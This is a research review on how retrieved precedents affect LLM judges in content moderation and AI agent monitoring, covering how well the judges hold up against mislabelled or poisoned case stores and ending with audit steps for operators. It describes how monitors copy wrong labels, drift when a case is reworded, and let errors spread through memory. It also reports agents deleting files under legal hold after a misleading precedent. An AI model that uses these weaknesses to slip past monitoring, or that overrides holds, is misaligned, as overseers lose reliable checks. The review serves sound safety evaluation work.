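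The experiment is therefore weak evidence that hybrids make better decisions. It does show that this hybrid's failures come from how the model reads cases. Even when a past case was relevant, the model extracted its factors correctly only about 80% of the time.

A program also can't supply the common sense that people leave out of written rules. *Know Your Limits* tested five language models, with and without a formal logic solver, on questions about what follows from a contract. Many of the legally sound conclusions followed by strict logic only with added assumptions that the contract didn't state. The deletion rule has the same gap. If a user names a folder, most people would assume that the agent may delete the files inside it. A program given only the rule that the agent may delete files the user has named would return "violation" until somebody added that assumption.

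## Are decisions better when they are derived from past cases?

A company can decide new cases directly from past decisions, without using factors. A program finds the most similar past cases and gives the new case the verdict that most of them received. Researchers have built several systems like this to moderate online content, and these usually match human moderators' decisions more often than models that only read written rules do. There is far less evidence on whether these systems treat similar cases alike.

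### Adopting the decisions of similar cases

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, which they first posted in 2023, derive each decision in three steps:

1. A program retrieves the 15 past cases closest in meaning to the new one. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about.
2. A person or a language model marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as not applicable.
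3. A program adopts the most common decision among the precedents. If two decisions tie, the one with the closest precedent wins.

One test case is a Reddit comment advertising a chat group for a game. If the model marked six of the retrieved comments as precedents and moderators had removed four of them, the program would remove the advertisement.

Chen and Zhang tested this on five groups. Three were Reddit communities, where the right answer was what the moderators had done with a comment. The other two rated how toxic social media posts were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the right answer was the group's average rating. One of these groups had been targets of toxic posts, and the other had only seen them. The table shows how much more accurate decisions were with past cases than with written rules, in percentage points.

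| Group | Gain for people | Gain for the model |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Saw toxic posts, never a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Saw toxic posts and was a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

These large gains come from small tests. The people deciding for r/Coronavirus saw a single batch of ten comments. The model was a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, which is several generations old, and a current model might apply the written rules much better. The model also answered 15 questions for each decision based on cases but only one for each decision based on rules, so some of the gain may come from combining many answers.

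In the toxicity task, the written rules also had the disadvantage of being the same for both groups, although being a target of toxic posts is associated with rating posts as more toxic. No single reading of the rules could match both groups' ratings, while the past ratings showed how each group differed. Precedents are useful here because they record unwritten habits. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) describes a hate speech classifier that retrieves passages of the policy instead of past decisions, and the paper acknowledges that gaps in the policy will lead to wrong labels.

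Past reviewers' habits are a less reliable guide to applying an agent's deletion rule. If those reviewers were lax about backups, a judge that copies them will be lax too, but it will still score well when the answer key comes from the same reviewers.

Two details of the procedure could also cause errors. When the model marks no case as a precedent, the program adopts the decision of the closest case. Going back to the policy or asking a person would be safer. The model also has access to each past decision while judging whether the case is relevant, so a model already likely to remove a comment could mark only the removals as precedents. Hiding the decisions until the model has judged relevance would prevent this.

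### Binding precedents and mere examples

Chen and Zhang also asked their human participants for their own final decision, which didn't have to follow the precedents they had marked. This let the researchers compare using the same cases as binding precedents, which determined the outcome, with using them only as examples for the person to consider.

In the four groups where binding precedents had helped significantly, examples gave no significant gain over written rules. This may be because people can recognise a similar case but still let their own opinion override it. But in r/AmItheAsshole, where users ask strangers to judge their personal conflicts, examples raised accuracy by 20 points, while binding precedents made no significant difference. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community may have been an exception because it is lenient toward ambiguous comments.

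This evidence for binding precedents is weaker than it looks. Chen and Zhang compared each version with written rules rather than with the other version, and a significant result for only one of them doesn't establish that the two versions differ. They also tested examples only on people, because the 15 cases would not fit into a single prompt for their model. Current models can process far more text at once, so a company could now run the missing comparison on its own judge.

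"Binding" also has a weaker meaning in Chen and Zhang's system than in Horty's models, where the a fortiori constraint means a single precedent can settle a new case. In Chen and Zhang's system, the majority wins, and a precedent on the losing side stays in the record even if it contradicts the new decision.

### A vote without a judge

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, go further and remove the language model from the final decision. Their system, CaseLaw, comes from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu (RedNote). A model called NoteCap first turns each post, including its images and video, into a structured summary. The summary quotes six to eight suspicious passages and states the post's main claim, topic, subtopic and type of expression. A second model converts the summary into an embedding, and a program retrieves the 16 closest precedents.

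Each precedent has its own similarity threshold and votes for its label only if the new post meets that threshold. The researchers set higher thresholds for precedents whose risk is implicit, because a loose match to such a case could wrongly flag a harmless post. The label with the most votes wins. A tie goes to the label whose voting precedents are more similar to the post on average, and if no precedent reaches its threshold, the post goes to a person.

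Suppose a user posts a complaint about men taking credit for women's work, and the program retrieves five precedents:

| Precedent | Label | Similarity | Threshold | Votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Medium risk | 0.91 | 0.85 | Yes |
| B | Low risk | 0.89 | 0.80 | Yes |
| C | Medium risk | 0.86 | 0.90 | No |
| D | Low risk | 0.84 | 0.82 | Yes |
| E | Safe | 0.80 | 0.75 | Yes |

Low risk wins with two votes, while medium risk and safe get one each. Without thresholds, C would also vote, low and medium risk would tie, and medium risk would win the tiebreak, which is based on average similarity.

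The company changes the policy by relabelling precedents, without retraining a model or editing a prompt. If it decides that posts like B are safe, a moderator relabels B, and the new post is then labelled safe by a vote of 2–1–1. Moderators find the affected precedents by searching for keywords and for cases similar to a few examples, then check each one before relabelling it. The system also stores the reason for each decision, but only for auditors to read, and the reasons don't affect the vote.

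### Accuracy after a policy change

Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, which expert moderators sorted into four levels of risk. They used 40,000 of the posts as the source of precedents and another 5,000 for testing. They simulated a policy change by adding four exemptions, such as one for factual discussion of a specific individual. The exemptions lowered the risk level of some posts and changed the labels of 10,000 in total.

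*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), one of the systems compared with CaseLaw, also uses past cases. This moderation system from Meta retrieves the two closest safe examples and the two closest unsafe ones. A language model then reads them and makes its own decision.

The table gives the share of posts that each system labelled correctly, averaged over the four risk levels.

| System | Original policy | After the change |
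|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| Model retrained on labelled posts | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Model shown examples with the old labels | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| Model given only the policy | 49.8% | 46.1% |

CaseLaw's lead over Class-RAG grows from about 5 points to about 17, but the other systems may not have received the new policy on equal terms. Lu and colleagues deliberately left the old labels on the examples in the fourth row. They do not make clear whether they relabelled Class-RAG's examples or retrained the third-row model on the new labels.

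The size of the drops suggests that the systems may not have applied the new policy. If a system that was right on 78.6% of posts kept applying the old policy, it would still be right on about the same share of the 80% of posts whose labels stayed the same, but would get nearly all the others wrong. Its accuracy would fall to about 63%, close to Class-RAG's 66.1%. The same estimate for the retrained model is 61%, and it scored 65.6%.

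CaseLaw, in contrast, received the new labels for its affected precedents. If the labels changed for a fifth of its 40,000 precedents, as they did for the posts overall, moderators supplied about 8,000 new labels. A fair test would give every system those labels. Until someone runs that test, the 5-point lead under the original policy is a better estimate of CaseLaw's advantage. Its lead on CoPro, a public collection of safe and unsafe prompts, was also about 5 points.

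The model given only the policy was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, so its poor score is weak evidence of how well a leading model would apply the new exemptions after reading them.

Class-RAG may also have struggled because relabeling its examples rarely makes it accept content it would otherwise flag. When its developers reversed every label in its library of examples, the system changed its verdict on 99.5% of the safe prompts but only 12.3% of the unsafe ones, which they attribute to the underlying model's safety training. All of Xiaohongshu's exemptions made the policy more lenient, so Class-RAG might have kept flagging newly allowed posts even with new labels.

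That resistance can help when someone mislabels a violent prompt as safe, because a judge that can overrule the label may catch the mistake, while a pure vote will copy it. But it also means the company can't rely on relabelling to relax its policy. New examples still helped Class-RAG with unfamiliar material. When the developers added examples to the library, its score on one outside collection of prompts rose from 0.23 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

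### Where the stability comes from

CaseLaw's voting program always gives the same result for the same summary and precedents, so any variation must come from earlier steps. To test this, Lu and colleagues replaced NoteCap with other models, summarised each of 5,000 posts five times with each model, and checked whether the five closest precedents changed between runs.

| Model writing the summary | Safe posts with changed precedents | Other posts with changed precedents |
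|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 22.6% | 17.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 16.8% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 11.6% | 7.6% |
| NoteCap | 0% | 0% |

Taking the language model out of the final decision doesn't guarantee repeatable verdicts. If a model still prepares the case, variation in its output can change which precedents count toward the verdict.

These percentages are based on changes in the precedents, and many of those changes may not have affected the verdict. Lu and colleagues define a measure of how often a post gets the same label in all five runs, but they report no result for it. They report that overall accuracy barely changed between runs, but that could happen even if the system got different posts wrong each time.

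Precedents aren't needed for repeatability, either. A company could get perfect repeatability by saving every verdict and returning it whenever the same input comes back. In another of Lu and colleagues' tests, a version of CaseLaw that skipped the summary and embedded the raw post had no measurable variation, but it correctly labelled only 69% of safe posts and 65% of unsafe ones. With the NoteCap summaries, the system was also repeatable, and the figures rose to 88% and 85%.

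Similar posts can still get different verdicts. In the earlier example, suppose the user rewords the complaint and its similarity to D falls from 0.84 to 0.81. D no longer reaches its threshold of 0.82, so low, medium and safe have one vote each. Medium risk wins the tie because A is the closest precedent. The rewording has raised the risk level even though the facts and the precedents are the same.

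A more serious post could also get a milder label, because an embedding doesn't record which label each fact supports. If the user added a threat, the post might move closer to safe posts that quote threats to condemn them. A system based on factors would treat the threat as a reason for a higher risk level, regardless of which posts the new wording resembled.

The results from Chen and Zhang and from Lu and colleagues are evidence that past cases can make decisions more accurate, but neither study measured how often rewording a case changes the verdict or how often a system contradicts itself on comparable cases. More accurate decisions are often more consistent, since correct verdicts on two similar cases can't contradict each other. But CaseLaw still mislabels about one post in six, and it could mislabel one of two nearly identical posts while labeling the other correctly.

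Each precedent added to the library can also change the verdicts on similar cases, so the same post might be judged safe in March and risky in April under an unchanged policy. The company should therefore record both the policy version and the library version with each verdict.

### What goes into the library

A good library of precedents needs to be both large and varied. CaseLaw's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 64.0 out of 100 with 1,000 precedents to 83.8 with 40,000. When three-quarters of the precedents had near-duplicates in the library, the score fell to 69.5. Near-duplicates take up places in the vote without adding information, and they often share labelling mistakes.

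Retrieving more cases for each decision helps only up to a point. CaseLaw improved considerably as the number of cases rose from 4 to 16, but changed by at most two percentage points between 16 and 24. In Chen and Zhang's experiments, some groups needed only 3 to 5 cases, while r/Games still improved at 10.

The balance between labels is a bigger problem for monitoring. When the most common label in CaseLaw's library had eight times as many precedents as the rarest, the F1 score fell to 69.3, and the share of posts the system found at its worst-recognised level fell from 77% to 51%. Real logs are far more lopsided. OpenAI's reviewer of agent actions approved about 100 requests for every one it denied. If a company copied such a log into a library, approvals would outweigh denials simply because there were so many more of them. The company would have to keep most of its denials and only a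 small, varied sample of its approvals.

Mistakes can also enter the library in bulk. Xiaohongshu adds cases from its moderation logs in batches, after people agree with at least 95% of the labels in a sample. A batch of 10,000 that just passes could contain about 500 wrong precedents, each of which could affect decisions on future posts. For a policy on irreversible actions, the company should have a person check every precedent that allows a dangerous action.

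### Past cases in agent monitoring

There is some evidence that past cases make judges of AI agents more accurate. In *AgentAuditor*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave judges labelled trajectories similar to the one under review, with a written explanation of each label. On the R-Judge collection, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 96.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and from 77.8% to 94.0% for GPT-4.1. Both models are now old, and stronger judges have fewer errors to correct.

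The choice of cases and the explanations both mattered. Three random cases with explanations raised Gemini's accuracy only to 82.8%, and three similar cases without explanations raised it to 83.3%. Showing the judge every stored case lowered its accuracy to 72.0%. The same model wrote the explanations after seeing the right label, so they may not match the human annotators' reasons.

Past cases can also set how strict a judge is. Luo and colleagues also built ASSEBench, the collection with both strict and lenient labels. Gemini matched 68.0% of the strict labels and 82.6% of the lenient ones. With past cases labelled to the same standard, it matched about 91% of each set.

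The judge in AgentAuditor can ignore the past cases, and so can the judge in *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026). *LiSA* tested how a safety judge can learn from its mistakes. Whenever the judge made an error on a simulated day of work, the system received a correction and could either retrieve the corrected cases later or turn them into general rules. The table gives average F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on tests of privacy and harmful agent behaviour.

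| What the judge received | All corrections right | 20% of corrections wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Similar corrected cases | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| General rules drawn from the cases | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

When the corrections were right, rules helped more than cases because one rule can cover many situations. But when some corrections were wrong, performance fell much more with rules than with cases, because a bad rule can affect a whole class of decisions. A mislabelled case misleads the judge only about similar cases.

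LiSA, the best system, combines general rules with narrower ones for areas where similar cases have different labels. It uses a general rule only after enough evidence has accumulated. If a rule has been right s times and wrong c times, LiSA models its reliability as a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution and takes a cautious estimate from the low end. At the 5th percentile, for example, a rule with one success and no failures scores 0.22, while one with 20 successes and no failures scores 0.87. A company could apply the same test to a precedent before letting it influence many decisions.

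Past decisions can also mislead a model that overlooks a relevant difference between cases. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, tested 13 open models small enough to run on one graphics card. The models decided whether to carry out requests such as deleting a file. In one scenario, a model correctly deleted a file after the legal department lifted a hold on it, then was asked to delete a similar file whose hold was still active. Violations were more common after the correct deletion than after the deletion of an ordinary file. For the most affected model, the rate rose from about 5% to 53%.

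Those models were following their own earlier actions in the same session, and Tian and colleagues had switched off their extended reasoning. A larger judge with a curated library may do better. Still, writing each file's status beside it removed most of the effect. The status works like a factor because it shows the model the relevant difference.

No published work appears to test binding precedents, or factors like those used in the field of AI and Law, for monitoring AI agents. The judges in Luo et al. and Kim et al. are given past cases but can disregard them, while the systems in which precedents determine the outcome moderate posts and comments. Researchers could reasonably start with ASSEBench, labeling the factors in its trajectories by hand. They could then run the same judge with the policy alone, with past cases as examples, and with binding precedents, and count how often each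 version gives conflicting verdicts on comparable trajectories.

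## Which part of a past case moves the verdict?

A past case gives a judge two kinds of information, the facts and the decision recorded for them. A judge that copies the decisions will repeat any mistakes in them, while one that compares facts may be swayed even when every recorded decision is right. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*. Four of their seven models followed the recorded decisions. Past cases with no recorded decision usually pushed the verdict away from the decision their own facts called for.

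### Near-copies of a close call

The judges in this audit decided requests for refunds, repairs and similar relief. Yao and colleagues paraphrased nine public policies, including those of Airbnb, Apple and the US tax authority, into five or six numbered criteria each. A judge received the criteria, a short fact sheet about the request and, in most conditions, three past cases. Even when it saw past cases, it had to decide by applying the written criteria to the facts. It answered APPROVE or DENY and gave a one-sentence reason.

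With help from an AI assistant, the researchers wrote 310 requests. They kept as close calls the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved one, two or three times out of four when it saw no past cases. For each close call, they wrote six near-copies, changing one to five details. Three are strong cases, which should be approved under the policy, and three are weak cases, which should be denied. They also wrote a second set of six, the same-rule set, changing only the criterion that makes the request a close call.

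The audit measures a label effect and a facts contrast. The label effect is how much the approval rate rises when the same three past cases are labeled APPROVE instead of DENY. The facts contrast is the approval rate when unlabeled past cases are strong minus the rate when they are weak. A judge that relied only on the policy would score about zero on both.

### Ten minutes of hot water

In one request, a guest books a four-person apartment for five nights, and the hot water runs out after about ten minutes of showering. The guest reports this on the first day with a video. The host answers that the tank is small and refills in an hour, and the guest stays. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work, but not minor inconveniences.

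In the weak cases, the shower head sprayed slightly to one side, the guests emptied the tank by leaving a tap on for an hour, or the guest complained three weeks after checkout without evidence. In the strong cases, the host cancelled the day before check-in, there was no hot water throughout a winter stay and the guest left on the second day, or there was no running water at all. DeepSeek decided the request six times in each condition.

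| Past cases shown | Label | Approvals out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 3 |
| Weak | DENY | 0 |
| Weak | APPROVE | 6 |
| Weak | None | 6 |
| Strong | None | 0 |

When shown the unlabelled weak cases, DeepSeek reasoned that a listed amenity was not functioning. When shown the strong ones, it called the same hot water problem "a minor inconvenience rather than a missing or non-functioning advertised amenity". It cited the same criterion both times, so an auditor who read only the explanations might not realise that the past cases had changed the verdict.

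### How DeepSeek used the labels

The pattern held across the 65 requests. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved 51.5% of the time. The table gives its approval rate with them.

| Past cases shown | All labelled DENY | No labels | All labelled APPROVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 32.1% | 58.5% | 76.7% |
| Strong | 6.4% | 34.6% | 40.0% |

Changing the labels on past cases from DENY to APPROVE raised approvals by 33.6 points when those cases were strong and 44.6 points when they were weak, an average of 39.1. Approvals rose under all nine policies. The effect was about the same size whether the cases appeared in a user's message, the judge's own earlier message or a tool's output.

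The label effect also appeared on requests that weren't close calls. Four runs are a crude way to find close calls, since a request that a judge approves 95% of the time would still have about a 19% chance of being selected. When the researchers ran DeepSeek 34 more times without past cases, it approved 41 of the 65 requests either less than 25% or more than 75% of the time. The label effect was 41.5 points on those 41 requests and 35.1 on the other 24. Temkit, by contrast, found that a judge's earlier verdicts on other items mattered most when the judge was uncertain.

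DeepSeek's approval rate varied much more when the past cases had wrong labels than when they had correct ones. When every label was correct, replacing three weak cases with three strong ones raised approvals only from 32.1% to 40.0%, because the labels and the facts affected the verdict in opposite directions. When every label was wrong, both affected it in the same direction, and approvals ranged from 6.4% to 76.7%.

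Following a wrong label can be good reasoning from precedent. Suppose the company had refunded a guest who complained about the hot water three weeks late and without evidence. The a fortiori constraint would require a refund for the guest who complained on the first day with a video. If the company had correctly denied the late complaint, that denial would not decide the new request either way.

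DeepSeek's verdicts don't fit that rule well, though. DENY labels lowered its approvals by 28 points compared with no labels on strong cases, where a denial would generally count against the weaker new request. The drop was 26 points on weak cases, where a denial shouldn't settle anything. DeepSeek seems mostly to have copied the label, whether or not the comparison supported it.

### Which models followed the labels

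Yao and colleagues repeated the test on small, medium and large models from Anthropic and OpenAI, three times per condition. Figures in the table are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks results they could distinguish from zero.

| Model | Label effect | Label effect, same-rule set | Facts contrast | Facts contrast, same-rule set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1* | +51.9* | −23.8* | −12.1 |
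| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2* | +31.3* | −22.1* | −13.3* |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0* | +23.1* | −27.2* | −31.3* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −3.6 | −19.0* | −40.5* |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3* | +36.4* | −19.5* | −30.3* |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | +2.3 | −12.8* | −25.1* |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −7.9* | −27.2* | −41.0* |

DeepSeek, Haiku, Sonnet and Luna followed the labels. The largest models, Opus and Sol, did not, and Sol moved slightly away from them with the same-rule set. An average change near zero can result from increases on some requests and decreases on others. With the same-rule set, APPROVE labels raised Opus's approvals on 11 requests and lowered them on 20, although some of those changes are probably noise, since each condition had three runs.

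Part of the gap between DeepSeek and the larger models may come from their reasoning settings rather than their size. DeepSeek answered without reasoning first, while the Claude and GPT models reasoned at a medium setting. In a separate test on invented policies, turning on DeepSeek's reasoning reduced its label effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points.

Models that resisted the labels on past cases were still influenced by the facts. All six Claude and GPT models approved less often when shown unlabelled strong cases than when shown unlabelled weak ones, with both sets of near-copies. The differences were largest for Opus and Sol, at about 41 points.

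### Telling the judge to ignore past decisions

Adding an instruction is the easiest remedy for bad labels, and Yao and colleagues tried two on DeepSeek. When they warned the judge that past decisions might have been recorded wrongly and that the written criteria determine the verdict, the label effect fell from 39.0 to 21.8 points. Telling the judge not to rely on recorded decisions at all reduced the effect only to 29.1 points. Explaining why the record might be unreliable may work better than forbidding its use, but the researchers did not report a direct test of the difference.

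Kapetanovic and colleagues also found that a warning only partly solved the problem. On marketing messages that an older classifier had mislabelled, GPT-4.1 with a warning answered correctly 29.7% of the time when it couldn't see the wrong label and 22.5% when it could. The gap was larger when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning instead, with 36.9% correct without the label and 22.5% with it. Hiding the label removes the problem more reliably than any instruction, but in Yao and colleagues' audit the facts of the past case could still influence the judge.

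### Wrong decisions in the store

In a working system, a search program chooses the past cases. Yao and colleagues built a store of all 780 near-copies, 12 for each request, and used a keyword search to retrieve three at a time. When they reversed every label in the store, DeepSeek's approval rate moved 24.9 points towards the wrong labels, while Opus and Sol showed no detectable shift.

A wrong label does more damage when the past case closely resembles the new one. DeepSeek's label effect was 39.6 points when the past cases were near-copies of the new request, but only 6.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero, when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. *Z-ICL* (2022) reported a similar pattern in ordinary text classification and called it the copying effect, because models tended to copy the label of an example that closely resembled the new input.

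Similar cases that aren't near-copies can still affect the verdict when a search program picks the best matches. When the store held no near-copies of the request being decided, reversing the labels moved DeepSeek by 15.6 points. A company whose requests follow a few templates, or whose agents repeat the same commands, will probably have many close matches in its store, which makes wrong labels a greater risk.

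A mistake can also multiply if the judge's own verdicts are added to the store. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes this in agents that learn from records of their earlier tasks. A faulty record can spoil the next task, and if the agent saves that result, the error can spread to later ones. Bad records can do harm even when the agent saves nothing new. When the researchers added errors to the starting memory of the agent AgentDriver and kept that memory fixed, its performance fell rapidly within 500 runs. A policy judge faces the same risk, since one wrong approval makes the next more likely, and the two could then support a third. Companies should add only decisions that a person has confirmed.

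### When correct cases reduce agreement with people

To see whether past cases improved the verdicts, three annotators judged 40 of the requests from the written policy alone, without knowing which past cases the models would see. They reached a consensus on whether to approve or deny 39 of them. DeepSeek's agreement with that consensus rose by 20.5 points when the labels on all three past cases happened to match it, and fell by 18.6 points when the labels contradicted it.

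However, a past case's label can be correct and still differ from the right answer to the new request. When given retrieved cases with correct labels, Opus agreed with the human consensus 19.7 percentage points less often than with no past cases, and Sol 15.4 points less often. Sol already matched the consensus in 94.9% of decisions without past cases, so it had little room to improve.

Reversing the labels made all of them wrong, but it raised Opus's agreement with people by 12.0 points from that lower level. It made no detectable difference to Sol. Correcting labels would therefore not have fixed the problem for these two models. The facts of the cases are a more likely cause, at least for Sol, which also agreed with people less often in all four conditions with unlabelled cases.

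### Distinguishing or a shifted standard?

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the facts contrast. A model may compare the new request with the strong cases and count what it lacks against it. Or the strong cases may raise the standard, so that an ordinary complaint looks trivial beside an apartment with no water.

The first resembles how lawyers distinguish cases, but it is legitimate only if the missing fact matters under the policy. Even then, it supports a weaker conclusion than the models drew. If a guest with no hot water deserves a refund, it doesn't follow that a guest with ten minutes of hot water doesn't deserve one.

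Some of the results support distinguishing. The strong cases in the original set often qualify on a criterion other than the disputed one. For example, a case may qualify because the host cancelled, which has no bearing on whether a short supply of hot water is a minor inconvenience. The same-rule cases always differ on the disputed criterion. The contrast was larger with the same-rule set for five of the six Claude and GPT models, as expected if they were comparing relevant facts. But it was smaller for Haiku and DeepSeek, and the original set still produced contrasts of 13 to 27 points.

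Other results look more like a shift in the model's standard. DeepSeek still had a facts contrast of −16.7 points when the cases were written for a different request, which makes a detailed comparison harder. Its contrast was also nearly the same on requests that people would approve (−24.6) and those they would deny (−25.0). If the model had been finding decisive differences, one might expect the cases to help it tell the two groups apart. Yao and colleagues rightly treat that comparison as inconclusive, because a model could also focus on differences that the policy makes irrelevant.

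Earlier work shows that a model's standard can shift even when it has no written policy to apply. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested four models that scored batches of documents for relevance to a search. Documents usually received lower scores after highly relevant ones than after irrelevant ones, although Llama 2 70B did the reverse in the longest batches. The models had also scored the earlier documents, so those scores, rather than the documents themselves, could have caused the shift.

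*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested those two influences separately. Five small models judged items in batches of 25, and the researchers replaced either the verdicts already given or the texts of the other items. Replacing the verdicts changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the texts changed 9% to 26%. These figures count changes in both directions, so they show that neighbouring texts affect decisions, but not that strong texts make the models judge more strictly.

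A reference case may also shift a judge's scoring scale even when it is not a relevant comparison. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026), judges saw one scored reply before scoring four new ones. A good reply raised accuracy as much when it answered an unrelated type of question as when it answered a related one. The gain was less than one point, though, and shifting all four scores equally would not have changed which reply won.

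A better experiment would show the judge the same close call beside two groups of unlabelled strong cases. One group would be stronger on the disputed criterion, such as apartments with no hot water at all. The other would deserve approval only on an unrelated criterion, such as a cancelled stay. People would rate the cases beforehand to make sure both groups were equally strong. If the judge is legitimately distinguishing between cases, only the first group should affect the verdict, whereas a general shift in its standard should reduce approval by a similar amount beside both groups. Repeating the experiment on requests where the policy gives a clear answer would show whether the drop in approval causes errors or only changes how the judge resolves doubt.

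### How far the results reach

The requests were close calls for DeepSeek, but not for the other models. Sol's 94.9% agreement with people suggests many of them were fairly easy for it. Nobody yet knows how strongly past cases would affect Sol's verdicts on requests that are difficult for it.

The drop in agreement with people was measured on 39 requests. The policy did not directly decide the answer for 35 of the 40 requests that the annotators judged, so a model that disagreed with the consensus may have reached a defensible verdict. The drop is still a concern for a company that wants its judge to decide as its staff would.

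The researchers also wrote the near-copies, again with an AI assistant. The annotators checked 70 and agreed with the intended answer every time, so the labels are probably sound. But real records are messier and seldom contain several variations on each new request. The audit also used short fact sheets, and a judge reading an agent's long trajectory may respond differently.

### Why past cases helped elsewhere

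These results seem to conflict with the large gains other researchers have measured. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) studied a live moderation system that sorts content into a detailed tree of safety categories. From about 300,000 labelled examples, they extracted more than 105,000 short pieces of guidance. Retrieving ten of these for each item raised accuracy from 67.6% to 90.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 69.3% to 86.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

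The studies define a right answer differently. Sun and Zhang's judges had to reproduce the operator's category boundaries, and the operator's earlier labels contain information about those boundaries that the list of categories leaves out. The same is true of the Reddit communities in Chen and Zhang's tests, where moderators' past decisions were the standard. Yao and colleagues' annotators worked from the written policy alone, so the past cases contained no information about how the annotators had read it.

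Most of Sun and Zhang's gain also came from choosing the exact category, so a judge that returned only "allowed" or "violation" would have gained far less. Guidance raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-8B from 46.7% to 82.1%, but the model had already flagged 95.7% of risky items as risky in some way. Guidance raised that share to 98.8%, while the share of harmless items wrongly flagged rose from 6.4% to 7.1%.

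The past cases also differed. In ordinary traffic, the closest past case often has the same answer as the new one. Yao and colleagues deliberately placed near-copies on both sides of each close call, so a past case's correct label is a poor guide to the new one. Sun and Zhang's guidance also describes when a rule applies, what mistake to avoid and what to do, so the judge doesn't have to work out which difference matters. That might reduce the facts contrast, but Sun and Zhang didn't measure it. Lu and colleagues' voting system avoids the contrast because no model reads the retrieved cases beside the new post.

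### Checks an operator can run

A company can repeat the audit with its own policy, model and records before it shows past cases to a judge.

1. Find requests that are close calls for the judge in use. Run each one at least ten times without past cases, because four runs let in too many requests that the judge nearly always decides the same way.
2. Write near-copies that change only the disputed criterion, some calling for approval and some for denial. Have a person who hasn't seen the intended answers confirm them from the policy.
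3. Show the same near-copies with APPROVE labels, with DENY labels and without labels, and compare the results with a search that returns nothing. Yao and colleagues used 14 conditions, which took 2,730 decisions per model for 65 requests and three runs. With one set of near-copies, eight conditions and 1,560 decisions would be enough.
4. If the system will tell the judge to ignore recorded decisions, rerun the test with that instruction in place and see how much of the label effect remains.
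5. Repeat the test with the real search program and a copy of the real store, then reverse the labels in the copy. A large shift means that people should check the stored decisions, starting with the cases that the program retrieves most often.
6. Compare the verdicts with human answers, both with and without past cases. If the judge agrees with people more often without them, leave them out, even if every label is correct.
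7. Run the audit again whenever the model changes. Averaged over both sets of near-copies, the label effects of Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 differed by about 34 points, so a result for one model may not hold for another from the same company.
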